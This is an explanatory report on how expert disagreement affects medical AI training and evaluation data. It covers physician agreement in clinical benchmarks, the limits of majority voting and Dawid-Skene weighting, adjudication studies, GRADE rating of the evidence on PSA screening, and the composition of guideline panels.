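In *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 20 emergency physicians judged how urgently people needed care, on a four-level scale from staying at home to going to the emergency department now. Having five physicians rate each case made it easier to tell a lone dissenter from a divided panel, and none of them saw the others' ratings. Although they could also choose a boundary between two neighbouring levels, their ratings in 217 of 667 cases (about a third) were too far apart for Linzmayer and colleagues to treat the answer as settled. The raters all came from emergency medicine, and the physicians on the project all worked in one university department, so a more varied group might have disagreed more.

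For the Chinese benchmark ClinConsensus, Zheng and colleagues had two groups of physicians, one of 90 and one of 45, make the same 82,500 decisions about whether a model's answer met a criterion. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which averages how well the groups matched on "met" and on "not met". The average across 11 models was 0.77. Each group marked about half the criteria as met, so this corresponds to agreement on roughly 77% of decisions.

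HealthBench physicians agreed at almost the same raw rate as the Chinese groups. But chance alone would give only about 50% agreement in the Chinese data, compared with 65% in HealthBench, so the Chinese groups' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.54. Comparing raw percentages between projects can therefore mislead.

Agreement in ClinConsensus also varied with the model whose answers the doctors were grading, from 0.71 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.84 for DeepSeek V3.2. According to Zheng and colleagues, the difficult answers were often broadly plausible but left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care or how to follow up. One doctor gives credit for what the answer seems to mean, while another wants it written down. A demonstration that names the emergency signs avoids this dispute.

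The criteria can be unclear as well. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) used five AI judges to look for faults in HealthBench Professional's criteria. A majority of the judges flagged 11% of criteria for combining several requirements in one item, and 56% for being too rigid or aimed at the wrong thing. These figures are rough because the judges agreed poorly about which criteria were faulty. Dixit and Hosseini did not test whether physicians disagree more about such criteria, though that seems likely.

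Giving doctors a reference answer only partly resolves their disagreement. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, asked ten physicians to mark short answers with the reference answer in front of them. Pairs of physicians agreed 84% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.61. They agreed much less about how difficult the questions were.

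Agreement also tends to fall when experts judge style. In *MATRI* (2026), a test of a maternal-health assistant, three medical professionals had an average weighted kappa of 0.45 for correctness but only 0.14 for communication quality. The test had only 59 answers, but it suggests that doctors may agree even less on what makes an answer well communicated than on what makes it correct.

Some studies report much better figures. *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) gives reliabilities of 0.75–0.94 for its five expert raters. These figures describe the average of five people's scores, which is more reliable than one person's. The standard conversion (the Spearman–Brown formula) gives about 0.37–0.76 for a single rater, which is the range that applies to a developer who hires only one expert.

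### Why agreement is not accuracy

OpenAI used GPT-4.1 to grade HealthBench and reported that it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes*, show how little this says about whether the grader is right. They took the 5,105 items that asked whether a response was factually accurate. Two physicians and GPT-4.1 had judged each one:

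| | Both physicians said yes | Physicians split | Both physicians said no |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 said yes | 3,175 | 1,050 | 246 |
| GPT-4.1 said no | 221 | 208 | 205 |

If GPT-4.1 was right every time, its accuracy is 100% and the physicians' average accuracy is 78.5%. If it was right only when both physicians agreed with it, it was right on 3,175 + 205 = 3,380 items, or 66.2%, and the physicians' average accuracy rises to about 88%. Both possibilities fit the table, so we can't tell from the agreement data which is true.

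The 66.2% figure is a minimum only if the physicians and GPT-4.1 were right whenever all three agreed, and they could have shared a mistake.

Disagreement puts an upper limit on accuracy. The two physicians disagreed on 1,258 items, about a quarter of the total. If every item has a right answer, at least one of them was wrong each time, so their average accuracy can't have been above 88%. Even complete agreement wouldn't set a lower limit, which requires checking the answers against something other than another opinion, such as the research evidence or, as Kaul and Khurshid would prefer, what happened to patients.

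### What a majority vote can do

The usual case for voting assumes that each doctor is more often right than wrong and that their mistakes are independent. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each doctor is right with probability p = 0.7. A majority of three is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.

For five doctors, the same reasoning gives

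p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)² = 0.837.

Adding more doctors raises the figure towards 100%, so it seems a developer could get nearly perfect answers from mediocre annotators by hiring enough of them.

Doctors' mistakes are correlated because doctors went to similar medical schools, read the same reviews and remember the same outdated advice. Suppose each doctor has a 90% chance of being right on three-quarters of the questions, but only a 10% chance on the remaining quarter, where most of the profession has learned something wrong. Each doctor is right 70% of the time, but voting improves accuracy much less than it would if their mistakes were independent.

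| Doctors voting | Independent mistakes | Mistakes concentrated in a quarter of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 73.6% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 74.6% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 75.0% |

A thousand doctors deciding by majority vote would still score 75%. Voting lowers accuracy on the hard quarter of the questions, where one doctor is right 10% of the time and a majority of three is right only 3% of the time.

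Agreement rates would hide the problem. Two doctors agree on 58% of questions if their mistakes are independent and on 82% if their mistakes are concentrated. A developer who chose the group with the higher agreement rate would get the one that voting helps less.

Shared sources have the same effect as shared training. In a survey of more than 1,000 physicians that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, 45% used OpenEvidence, an AI service that answers clinical questions from published sources. If five annotators copy their answer to a question from the same service, the developer pays for five votes but gets close to one independent opinion. Annotators who start from the same model's draft could create the same problem.

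A vote can also look more decisive than it is. In most of their benchmark, Philipp and colleagues assigned two physicians to each question and added a third when the first two had not settled an answer. The third physician settled 92% of these answers. But a third vote almost always creates a majority when the only options are "correct" and "incorrect", so the 92% does not measure how often the majority was right.

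The calculation also applies only to questions that have a right answer. There is a right answer for the PSA test's false-positive rate, but not for how to weigh the test's benefits against its harms, so a vote on how to weigh them only counts the doctors' preferences.

### Weighting the voters

A simple vote counts a careful specialist and a careless one equally. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate how reliable each rater is without knowing the right answers. Their model assumes that every item has a true category k, which occurs with frequency π_k, and that rater j gives answer y with probability θ_j(y | k) when the truth is k. The probability of all the answers to one item is then

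Σ_k π_k × Π_j θ_j(y_j | k),

which adds up, over every possible truth, how likely the raters were to answer as they did.

Neither the true answers nor the raters' error rates are known at the start, so the method estimates each in turn. It first provisionally treats the majority answers as true and counts how often each rater disagrees with them. It then uses those error rates to recalculate how likely each answer is to be true, giving reliable raters more weight, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

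For example, suppose the method has estimated that Dr A is right 90% of the time and Drs B and C are each right 60% of the time, whichever answer is true. The two answers are equally common. Dr A says "yes" and the other two say "no". The odds in favour of "yes" are

(0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6) = 4,

so "yes" has an 80% probability even though it lost the vote.

The method has been common in crowdsourcing, where some workers click at random and others try hard. Later versions also account for features such as the difficulty of each item. The method is less promising for a panel of doctors because it assumes that raters make their mistakes independently once the truth is fixed, and shared training breaks that assumption. If Drs B and C learned the same wrong rule, they will often agree, and the method can then treat their agreement as a sign of skill and mark Dr A down for being right.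 It also works only on categories, so a developer would first have to break a written answer into separate decisions, such as whether it recommends the test.

### Talking it over

In a discussion, unlike a vote, one doctor can show the others what they missed. A well-known early test comes from Google's work on diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease that can cause blindness. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), three retina specialists graded 1,958 photographs separately and then discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus.

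Each specialist, working alone, found between 74% and 82% of the cases of moderate or worse disease identified in the final consensus. A majority vote of their first grades would have found 88%. The other 12% were found only through discussion. The gain from voting is about what we would expect if the specialists made independent mistakes, which is plausible for this task because different people will overlook different tiny spots.

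Three other eye doctors graded the photographs. When their majority differed from the consensus, the most common reasons were missed microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels) and dust or lens marks that looked like disease. The specialists also discovered unclear definitions through their discussions. For instance, some had been counting deposits within a wider area than the protocol allowed, and they corrected this together.

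The same three specialists gave the first grades and set the final standard, so the study can't show that discussion brought them closer to the truth, but it does show a sensible way to use experts' time. Krause and colleagues trained their model on more than 1.6 million images with ordinary grades, and used only 3,737 images with grades settled by discussion to choose its settings. Sharper images clearly helped the model detect mild disease when they tested it against grades settled by discussion, but the benefit almost disappeared when they tested it against majority votes.

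Sleep recordings proved harder. In *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019) asked 36 sleep technologists, in panels of three, to assign each 30-second stretch of a recording to one of five sleep stages. In face-to-face trials, the people who were most dominant or seemed most expert had swayed the others, so the researchers moved the discussion online and made it anonymous. Each technologist reviewed the disputed stretches in turn, saw the others' reasons, and had to cite at least one rule from the scoring guideline.

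The technologists initially disagreed on 4,543 of 10,349 stretches, or 44%. After three rounds of review, 37% of those disputes remained, or 16% of all stretches, even though the task had five categories and a detailed rulebook. *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018), an earlier study of crowd workers, found that discussion can make text labels more accurate but, as its title indicates, does not resolve every dispute.

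These studies predate chatbots, and their experts chose between a few fixed labels. Researchers have since applied adjudication to chatbots' written answers, where it seems to work less well. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, two medical experts separately adjudicated some of the same passages for factual errors and agreed on 81% of them. But they answered "error" so often (89% of the time) that chance would have produced about 80% agreement. Pairs of professional fact-checkers agreed on about two-thirds of the passages they both adjudicated. If one adjudicator decides the final label, a different adjudicator might well have chosen another.

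Adjudication can also miss errors that every annotator overlooks, because most projects use it only when annotators disagree. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, 389 of the 834 passages reached the adjudicators only because GPT-5 had flagged a possible error that the first annotators had not marked. The adjudicators found errors in most of the 834. A project that reviewed only disputes between people would have accepted many of these passages as correct. It is therefore worth also reviewing some unanimous answers and anything that conflicts with a source.

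Experts' time is expensive, so it helps to know which disputes are worth discussing. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a study of AI answers about blood cancer patients, a senior haematologist settled disagreements and classified them, partly by whether they would change a clinical decision. A developer could save panel meetings for disputes that would change a decision and let one experienced doctor settle the rest.

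### Keeping the whole spread of answers

The alternative is to leave some disagreements unresolved. If three emergency physicians would have a patient see a doctor within two days and two would send the patient to hospital now, a majority label records only the first view. Missing an emergency may be far worse than an unnecessary trip, so a developer might reasonably prefer the minority's advice, but can do so only if the data still include those two votes.

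Early evidence for this also came from eye photographs. Schaekermann and colleagues report in their sleep study that another team trained a separate model to imitate each grader, then combined the models' predictions. The combined predictions matched the grades reached through discussion better than a single model trained on majority labels did.

Linzmayer and colleagues kept all five ratings for their 217 ambiguous cases and compared them with repeated answers from 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, which are no longer the newest. No model closely matched the physicians' spread of answers, and the models generally varied less than the physicians. A simple accuracy test would not have shown this difference.

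Five ratings are still a small sample. When Linzmayer and colleagues replaced one physician's rating with a model's, the panel's middle rating changed in 32–39% of the ambiguous cases. If a profession is split 60:40, a panel of five will be unanimous about 9% of the time. Developers should therefore be careful about telling users that "60% of doctors recommend" something because three of the five panelists did.

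Keeping the spread in the data helps the person writing the demonstration decide when the answer should mention a disagreement and which side to favour if waiting is dangerous. It doesn't mean that the model should reproduce the spread at random, as it did in the earlier example of 100 doctors.

The writer also needs to know what the experts disagree about, and models may be able to help. Linzmayer and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 the physicians' ratings and asked it to identify the question that divided them and then choose a level of urgency. An expert physician reviewed 20 of the most disputed cases and rated the model's account of the dispute at least 4 out of 5 every time. The same physician agreed with the model's chosen level in only 10 of the 20 cases, and with the panel's middle rating in 6. This is one reviewer's opinion of a few very hard cases, but it suggests that a model could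 draft an account of why the doctors differ, and people could then decide whether the answer needs a missing fact, a search of the evidence or a plain statement that doctors disagree.

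## How does medicine grade the evidence behind a recommendation?

A doctor who writes "I recommend a PSA test" has judged how good the evidence is and whether the benefits outweigh the harms, but the reader sees only the recommendation. Guideline panels that use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) first rate the certainty of the evidence for each outcome, then decide what to recommend and how strongly, and they publish both judgements.

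The instructions for doing this are spread across many papers published over 20 years. In *Why Core GRADE is needed* (2025), Gordon Guyatt, a methodologist at McMaster University, concedes that they are out of date and poorly organised. He and his colleagues therefore published a shorter version, Core GRADE, in seven BMJ papers in 2025. The GRADE working group has not formally endorsed it, but the main steps are the same as in the full system.

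### From a question to a set of trials

Reviewers first specify a population, an intervention, a comparison and the outcomes they care about, a format that *Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt, 2025) calls PICO. For PSA screening, the population might be men with no diagnosis of prostate cancer, the intervention regular PSA tests, and the comparison no screening. A question about men with a BRCA2 variant, or about PSA tests followed by MRI scans, would need different evidence.

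Next they rank the outcomes by how much each should count in the decision. In May 2026, Cochrane, an international organisation that produces systematic reviews, updated its review of PSA screening, *Prostate-specific antigen (PSA) test for prostate cancer screening*. In the update, Franco, Hwang and Jung (2026) ranked death from prostate cancer, death from any cause and adverse events as critical, and quality of life and new cancer diagnoses one step lower, as important. This ranking is already partly a value judgement. Many men would call incontinence critical, but the review's only trial figures on adverse events are for deaths from a biopsy or from treatment.

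Franco and colleagues then searched eight databases and two trial registers up to November 2025, with no language restriction. Two reviewers independently chose the trials and extracted the data. They found six randomised trials with 789,086 men.

### Rating certainty

Evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty, because chance alone decides who gets the treatment and the groups should otherwise be alike. Evidence from other studies starts at low, because people who choose a treatment often differ from people who don't, and statistical adjustment may miss some of the differences. Reviewers then lower the rating by one level for a serious problem, or two for a very serious one. They look for five kinds of problem:

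| Reason for lowering | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Weaknesses in how researchers ran the studies | Patients know which treatment they got, and this affects the symptoms they report |
| Inconsistency | Results differ between studies and nobody can explain why | One PSA trial finds fewer deaths and another does not |
| Indirectness | The studies covered different people, treatments or outcomes from those in the question | A Black man asks about a test that researchers tried mostly on White men |
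| Imprecision | The plausible range for the effect is too wide | The range includes both a useful benefit and a trivial one |
| Publication bias | Unfavourable results stay unpublished | A company publishes only the trials that favour its drug |

Reviewers apply these criteria to all the studies of an outcome together. For risk of bias, *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) suggests lowering the rating if weak studies carry more than about 55–65% of the weight in the combined result. If sound studies carry a substantial share of the weight and their results clearly differ from those of the weak studies, reviewers should use only the sound studies and not lower the rating. In a review of steroids for pneumonia, patients given steroids left hospital 1 day earlier in the sound trials and 4.4 days earlier in the weak ones, and the reviewers used the 1-day estimate.

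Publication bias is the hardest to judge, because reviewers have to guess at studies they can't see. Guyatt and colleagues describe an investigation of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency considered 38 of them positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the 36 negative or questionable trials, 22 stayed unpublished and 11 were published as if they were positive. Someone who read every published trial would have counted 48 positive results out of 51, although the agency considered only about half of the registered trials positive.

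In the full system, reviewers can also raise the rating of non-randomised evidence for three reasons, including a large effect and a dose-response gradient, where more of the treatment goes with more of the effect. If a treatment at least doubles or halves a risk, unmeasured differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the whole effect, so reviewers consider raising the rating one level, or two for a fivefold change. For example, babies who sleep on their fronts have about 4.5 times the odds of sudden infant death, which is enough to raise the rating one level. A dose-response gradient can mislead. Studies once linked each extra cup of coffee to more pancreatic cancer, but heavy coffee drinkers also smoked more.

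The third reason is that the remaining bias probably works against the finding, for example if the sicker patients got the drug and still did better. *Evidence-Based Clinical Recommendations on the Appropriateness of Prescriptions and Diagnostic Tests*, a guideline on food allergy in children, uses all three reasons, while Core GRADE keeps only the first two.

Some harms can be measured without a comparison group. Hardly anyone's bowel perforates in a given month without a colonoscopy, so a study of 97,000 people who had one can show with high certainty that the procedure causes a perforation in 0.85 of every 1,000 people. The side effects of prostate treatment are harder to measure this way, because many older men have erectile or urinary problems without treatment.

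### How big a benefit counts?

In GRADE, whether reviewers lower a rating for imprecision depends on both the confidence interval and the minimal important difference, the smallest change that patients would consider important. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with another result from the steroid trials. Steroids prevented 29 deaths per 1,000 pneumonia patients, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 52. If reviewers set the minimal important difference at 5 deaths per 1,000, the whole interval is above that threshold and the rating stays the same. If they set it at 10, the interval crosses the threshold and they lower the rating.

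The choice matters even more for PSA screening, where the benefit is small. Franco and colleagues assume that 16 in 1,000 men die of prostate cancer without screening. For the effect of screening they rely on ERSPC, the large European trial that followed men for 23 years. It found a rate ratio of 0.87, with a confidence interval from 0.80 to 0.95. So screening prevents

16 × (1 − 0.87) ≈ 2.1 deaths per 1,000 men,

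and the plausible range is 0.8 to 3.2. Under the Core GRADE rules, three teams could treat this result in three ways:

| Smallest important difference | Statement whose certainty they rate | Does the range cross the line? |
|---|---|---|
| Anything above zero | Screening prevents some deaths | No |
| 1 death per 1,000 | Screening prevents an important number of deaths | Yes, just |
| 5 deaths per 1,000 | Screening makes little or no difference to deaths | No |

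The last team could use the same trial as a team that reported a benefit and still report "little or no difference", without lowering its certainty rating for imprecision. Franco and colleagues chose 1 per 1,000, and they warn that interpretation of their findings is "highly sensitive" to such choices.

Franco and colleagues' own review shows how confusing this can be. In one trial, a newer method that combines PSA with other blood markers and MRI scans raised the rate of prostate cancer diagnoses by 85%. They describe this as "little to no effect" because the absolute increase was below their threshold of 10 per 1,000. The review's plain-language summary, Cochrane's *Is a blood test (PSA) an effective screening method for prostate cancer?*, repeats this description, but its key messages state that the method likely finds more cancers. Both statements are defensible, but a training answer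 that included only one of them would mislead the reader.

### What the PSA trials found

For every 1,000 men, the review estimates these effects of PSA screening compared with no screening:

| Outcome | Effect of screening per 1,000 men | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Death from prostate cancer | 2 fewer (1 to 3 fewer) | Moderate |
| Death from any cause | 5 fewer (0 to 15 fewer) | Low |
| Diagnosis of metastatic cancer | 5 fewer | Low |
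| Diagnosis of any prostate cancer | 36 more | Moderate |
| Diagnosis of localised cancer | 34 more | Moderate |
| Death from biopsy or treatment | 0.01 more (0.02 fewer to 0.08 more) | Low |
| Quality of life | Little or no difference | Low |
| Incontinence, impotence, biopsy infections | No evidence from these trials | Not rated |

Reviewers match their wording to the certainty of the evidence, so a careful reader can infer the rating from the sentence. For example, they write that screening "likely" reduces deaths from prostate cancer, where the evidence is of moderate certainty, and that it "may" reduce deaths from any cause, where the certainty is low.

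Most of the estimated reduction of 5 deaths from any cause per 1,000 is probably chance, because screening prevents only 2 deaths from prostate cancer per 1,000 and the range around the 5 goes down to zero. Cochrane's plain-language summary mistakenly reports the 5 as deaths from prostate cancer, which overstates that benefit by more than double.

The number of extra diagnoses is also less certain than it looks. The ASCO Post's *Extended ERSPC Analysis Demonstrates Long-Term Mortality Benefit of PSA Screening* reports one death prevented for every 456 men invited and every 12 men diagnosed. If those 12 are the additional diagnoses, that makes about 26 per 1,000 men invited (1,000 × 12 ÷ 456), while Cochrane gives 36. The gap may arise because GRADE reviewers usually multiply a relative effect by an assumed baseline risk instead of subtracting one group's total from the other's.

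Follow-up time changes the balance too. After 16 years the trial had prevented one death for every 628 men invited, with 18 diagnoses for each death prevented. By 23 years both figures had fallen by about a third. The ASCO Post also reports that only 24% of biopsies found cancer. This figure measures false alarms, not overdiagnosis as the ASCO Post suggests, since a man whose biopsy finds nothing has not been diagnosed.

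The biggest gap is in the last row of the table, because these trials did not systematically collect data on the harms that worry men most. The UK NSC's figures for side effects six years after surgery or radiotherapy allow a rough estimate. If half of the 36 extra men had one of these treatments, about 6–9 would have erectile problems and 1 or 2 would be incontinent, though some would have had these problems anyway. A GRADE reviewer would be right to lower the rating of this estimate for indirectness, because it combines figures from different groups of men and guesses the share who have treatment. Cochrane's *Screening modestly reduces prostate cancer deaths* points decision-makers to other studies for these harms, such as the ProtecT trial of prostate cancer treatments.

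### From evidence to a recommendation

A panel needs to consider more than the certainty of the evidence when deciding what to recommend. In *Core GRADE 7*, Guyatt (2025) asks panels to start with what matters to an individual patient: the balance of benefits, harms and burdens, the certainty of the evidence, and patients' values and preferences. Cost, feasibility, acceptability and equity come second, and matter most when a panel advises a whole health system. Panels should also state the values behind their recommendation, for example that they gave more weight to avoiding a rare death than to avoiding common side effects.

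The panel then makes the recommendation strong or conditional (older papers often use "weak" for conditional). It is strong if the benefits clearly outweigh the harms, or the reverse, and conditional if the balance is closer. The difference lies in what people should do next. A lung transplant guideline, *European society for organ transplantation clinical practice guideline on prevention and treatment*, defines the two roughly as follows:

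| | Strong ("we recommend") | Conditional ("we suggest") |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | All or almost all informed people would follow the advice | Most informed people would follow it, but a substantial number would not |
| Clinicians | Give most patients the recommended care | Expect different patients to choose differently, and spend time helping each one decide |

A conditional recommendation differs from a strong one in more than strength, because it calls for the doctor to discuss the choice with the patient. A doctor who simply follows the suggested option for every patient has misread it.

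High-certainty evidence does not guarantee a strong recommendation. If excellent trials showed that a drug adds two months of life and causes constant nausea, patients would still disagree about whether to take it. Low-certainty evidence should lead to a conditional recommendation except in special circumstances.

Under these rules, PSA screening seems to warrant a conditional recommendation, whether a panel is for or against it. GRADE panels normally rate overall certainty by the lowest-rated critical outcome, which here would be low. Even with better evidence, informed men would still disagree about the trade-off. Cochrane's reviewers see their findings similarly. Philipp Dahm, the senior author, thinks they support discussing screening with well-informed men who have a good life expectancy, and Juan Franco, the first author, says they are not a blanket endorsement.

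### Why three bodies give different advice

*GRADE guidelines 15 going from evidence to recommendation* quotes the motto "globalize the evidence, localize the decisions" for this stage. Summaries of the evidence should be much the same everywhere, while recommendations can differ. The PSA case only partly fits this motto, because the bodies involved looked at different evidence and also weighed it differently. They also don't all use GRADE.

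In *Screening for Prostate Cancer*, the US Preventive Services Task Force (2018) gave PSA screening a C for men aged 55 to 69 and a D for men aged 70 and over. The Task Force uses its own letter grades, which combine the size of the net benefit with how certain it is. A C means that the net benefit is small and that clinicians should offer the service selectively. For PSA screening, they should leave the decision to the man and not screen anyone who doesn't express a preference for it. A D means that the Task Force recommends against the service. A doctor could easily mistake the C for a sign of poor evidence. GRADE avoids this confusion by reporting the certainty of the evidence and the strength of the recommendation separately.

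The UK National Screening Committee (UK NSC) checks each possible programme against a list of criteria and advises ministers for or against it, without grading the advice as strong or conditional. According to its *UK NSC opens consultation on draft prostate cancer screening recommendation* (2025), the committee recommends a programme only if peer-reviewed evidence shows that the whole pathway, including the later tests and treatment, would do more good than harm to the group as a whole. This standard is hard to meet when the trials barely measured the harms of treatment. The committee has left some room to change its mind by announcing in August that its prostate cancer screening model would remain open and under review.

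The Task Force and the American Cancer Society differ partly because the Task Force issued its advice years before the 23-year results. The American Cancer Society gives stronger evidence of benefit as a reason for its new advice. For men aged 70 to 74, the Task Force advises against testing, while the American Cancer Society considers the balance of benefits and harms uncertain and wants each man to decide for himself.

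The American Cancer Society and the UK NSC both made their decisions in 2026 and had the 23-year results, so new results can't explain why they differ. They disagree partly about how far MRI scans and active surveillance limit the harm, which is a factual question that a large enough trial could settle. The rest of the disagreement comes from values and cost, so they could agree on every number in the table and still give the 58-year-old different advice.

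### How far can anyone rely on the ratings?

GRADE involves judgement at nearly every step, so two careful teams can follow the rules and reach different ratings. They can disagree from the start, when they assess individual studies for bias. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues report that raters agree poorly when they use RoB 2, Cochrane's current tool for assessing bias in randomised trials, and that teams often misuse ROBINS-I, an equivalent tool for non-randomised studies. They prefer a simpler tool, ROBUST-RCT, but reviewers have little experience with it.

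Teams also disagree about how many faults make a study unsound. Guyatt and colleagues describe a review of drugs to prevent stomach bleeding in which one fault made a trial high-risk. Reviewers of research on red meat required two faults, and reviewers of antipsychotics and bone fractures required three. A study with two faults would have failed in the first two reviews and passed in the third. Guyatt and colleagues accept a threshold of one or two and consider anything higher questionable. They admit that nobody knows, or is likely to find out, how often a risk of bias leads to actual bias.

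In the 2013 version of the PSA review, Cochrane's reviewers rated two trials as having a low risk of bias. ERSPC found fewer prostate cancer deaths with screening, and an American trial called PLCO did not. Combined, the two trials showed almost the same death rate with and without screening. In 2026, the reviewers had concerns about the conduct of every trial except ERSPC, and took their main estimate from ERSPC alone. They attribute the new conclusion mostly to longer follow-up, which is surely part of the reason, but the result also depends on their lower opinion of PLCO.

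The systematic review published this November reached nearly the same estimate for repeated screening, with the same certainty rating. This agreement is less reassuring if that review also relies heavily on ERSPC, because two teams that trust the same trial will tend to reach the same answer, just as doctors with the same training do.

Critics also worry that a GRADE rating makes weak research look respectable. One reader wrote to the BMJ in response to Guyatt and colleagues' introduction to the Core GRADE series, arguing that people often use the system to lend credibility to flawed studies when they should be examining the trials closely. Core GRADE partly addresses this by providing flow charts for the main decisions and asking reviewers to state their thresholds, so outsiders can see where they disagree, but the flow charts won't help reviewers who haven't read the trials properly.

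The minimal important difference raises a similar concern, because it brings a value judgement into what looks like a rating of evidence. Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues accept this and reply that the judgement should reflect the values of patients or the public. They also allow reviewers to use zero as the threshold and leave guideline panels to judge importance. This only partly addresses the concern, because reviewers still have to decide what counts as "little or no difference" when an effect is close to zero.

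### Strong advice on weak evidence

The rule that low-certainty evidence leads to conditional advice has exceptions, and panels describe them differently. The Brazilian Society of Anesthesiology's *Consensus recommendations on perioperative mechanical ventilation strategies* allows a strong recommendation on low- or very low-certainty evidence if, for example, the treatment has a clear benefit, minimal risk or low cost, or if there is no safe alternative. The exception for having no safe alternative makes sense in an emergency, when a doctor has to act. The exception for clear benefit is harder to accept, because it isn't obvious how a panel can know that a benefit is clear from very low-certainty evidence. A panel that interprets the exceptions loosely could make almost any recommendation strong.

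Most GRADE recommendations are conditional, according to *Personalised decision-making in hepatocellular carcinoma*, a review of decisions about liver cancer. People who write training answers from guidelines will therefore need "this depends on what matters to you" more often than "you should". They also need to check strong recommendations before presenting them as plain instructions, since the certainty of the evidence may be low.

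### When the evidence is an expert's opinion

Many questions have no good studies to grade. Nagavci, Gáspár and Lakatos (2025), in *Defining expert opinion in clinical guidelines*, examined what medical societies tell their panels to do in this situation. They identified 473 societies involved in guidelines and found methods manuals in English for 98 of them.

Expert opinion appears in 65 of the 98 manuals. In 47 of those, its role is to fill gaps in the evidence, and in 5, to interpret existing evidence. The other 13 do not make clear how panels should use it. The European Society for Medical Oncology's manual, for instance, has only one sentence on it, which states that recommendations rest on the available data and the authors' collective expert opinion.

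Medical societies don't all mean the same thing by "expert opinion". The American Urological Association uses it for statements that a panel agrees on without any published evidence, from its members' training, experience and judgement. The American College of Cardiology and American Heart Association include case studies and standard practice. The American Academy of Neurology's definition covers inferences from how a disease usually develops. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists lists expert opinion as the lowest level of evidence, while the Infectious Diseases Society of America does not count it as evidence. Nineteen societies call it "consensus" or something similar, which could lead a reader to think that a panel had reviewed studies and agreed about them.

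GRADE is the most common grading system in these manuals, used in 52 of the 98. It has no explicit place for expert opinion. Among societies whose manuals never mention expert opinion, 83% use GRADE, compared with 47% of those that use opinion to fill gaps. Still, 22 societies use GRADE and also fill gaps with expert opinion.

These figures come from rulebooks, so they show what panels may do, not how many recommendations rest on opinion. In earlier work, Nagavci and colleagues found that half of the infectious disease guidelines published between 2018 and 2023 permitted recommendations based on opinion. Three-quarters of the societies had no manual the researchers could find and use, and those societies may be looser in practice.

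People who helped to build GRADE disagree about how panels should treat expert opinion. Holger Schünemann and colleagues want panels to keep opinion separate from evidence. When there are no studies, they would have panel members record their experience, such as how many patients they have treated and what happened to them, on structured forms, and call the result "expert evidence". Benjamin Djulbegovic and Guyatt reply that evidence always needs interpreting, so every guideline depends on consensus to some extent, and a sharp division between evidence-based and consensus-based guidelines is misleading. Nagavci and colleagues agree that all evidence needs interpreting, but point out that many panels also use opinion where there is no evidence to interpret. They propose a single broad definition of expert opinion that covers clinical experience, judgement, indirect or very low-quality evidence,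 and reasoning from how the body works.

The broad definition describes current practice well, but Schünemann's forms would be more useful to a developer. Another doctor can check or dispute a statement like "Eight of our ten panel members have seen this complication." The label "expert opinion" could mean that, or that the most senior person in the room felt strongly.

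## How does a guideline panel reach agreement, and how reliable is the result?

Members of a guideline panel usually rate a list of statements or cases in private, see the group's ratings, read or discuss the reasons for them, and rate again. This gives a developer much clearer evidence of where experts agree than a vote among annotators does. But two panels that follow the same procedure can reach different conclusions, and a panel's members can come to agree more without becoming more accurate.

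### Who sits on the panel

Under the US Institute of Medicine's 2011 standards for trustworthy guidelines, a panel should include clinicians from the relevant specialties, experts in research methods, and people the guideline will affect, including a current or former patient. The panel needs methods experts because a good surgeon may never have learned to tell a sound trial from a weak one. Patients can tell the panel what it is like to live with a side effect.

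Candidates declare their interests in writing before they join, including income from treatments they provide. Members with a conflict of interest should be a minority, the chair should have none, and funders should have no role in writing the guideline. The 2015 principles of the Guidelines International Network, an association of guideline organisations, are stricter about voting. Under these principles, someone with a direct financial conflict may share their knowledge with the panel but should not help decide the direction or strength of a recommendation.

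Outsiders can check some of this afterwards. Reviewers who use AGREE II, a tool for appraising guidelines, score 23 items from 1 to 7, including whether the funder influenced the content and how the panel dealt with competing interests. ECRI, a nonprofit research organisation, vets guidelines against the Institute of Medicine's standards, and a BMJ blog post describes NEATS, a similar tool for checking guidelines against those standards. These tools assess how a panel worked, so a guideline can score well and still give bad advice.

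Patients may have little influence even when they take part. In *Reference standard for the prevention and management of hospital falls* (Morris, Said and colleagues, 2025), 4 of the 38 people in the rounds took part as users of hospital care. Statements needed 80% support, so those four could not have blocked a statement by themselves.

A panel's mix of specialties clearly affects the result. Hutchings and Raine (2006), in *A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments produced by formal consensus*, found that doctors who perform a procedure tend to rate it as more appropriate than other doctors do. Doctors are also more critical of performance criteria that apply to their own work. Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues (2001), in *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual*, report that in several mixed panels, the doctors who perform the procedure gave the highest ratings, followed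 by doctors in related specialties and then primary care doctors. Panels from a single discipline approve more uses of a procedure than mixed panels do.

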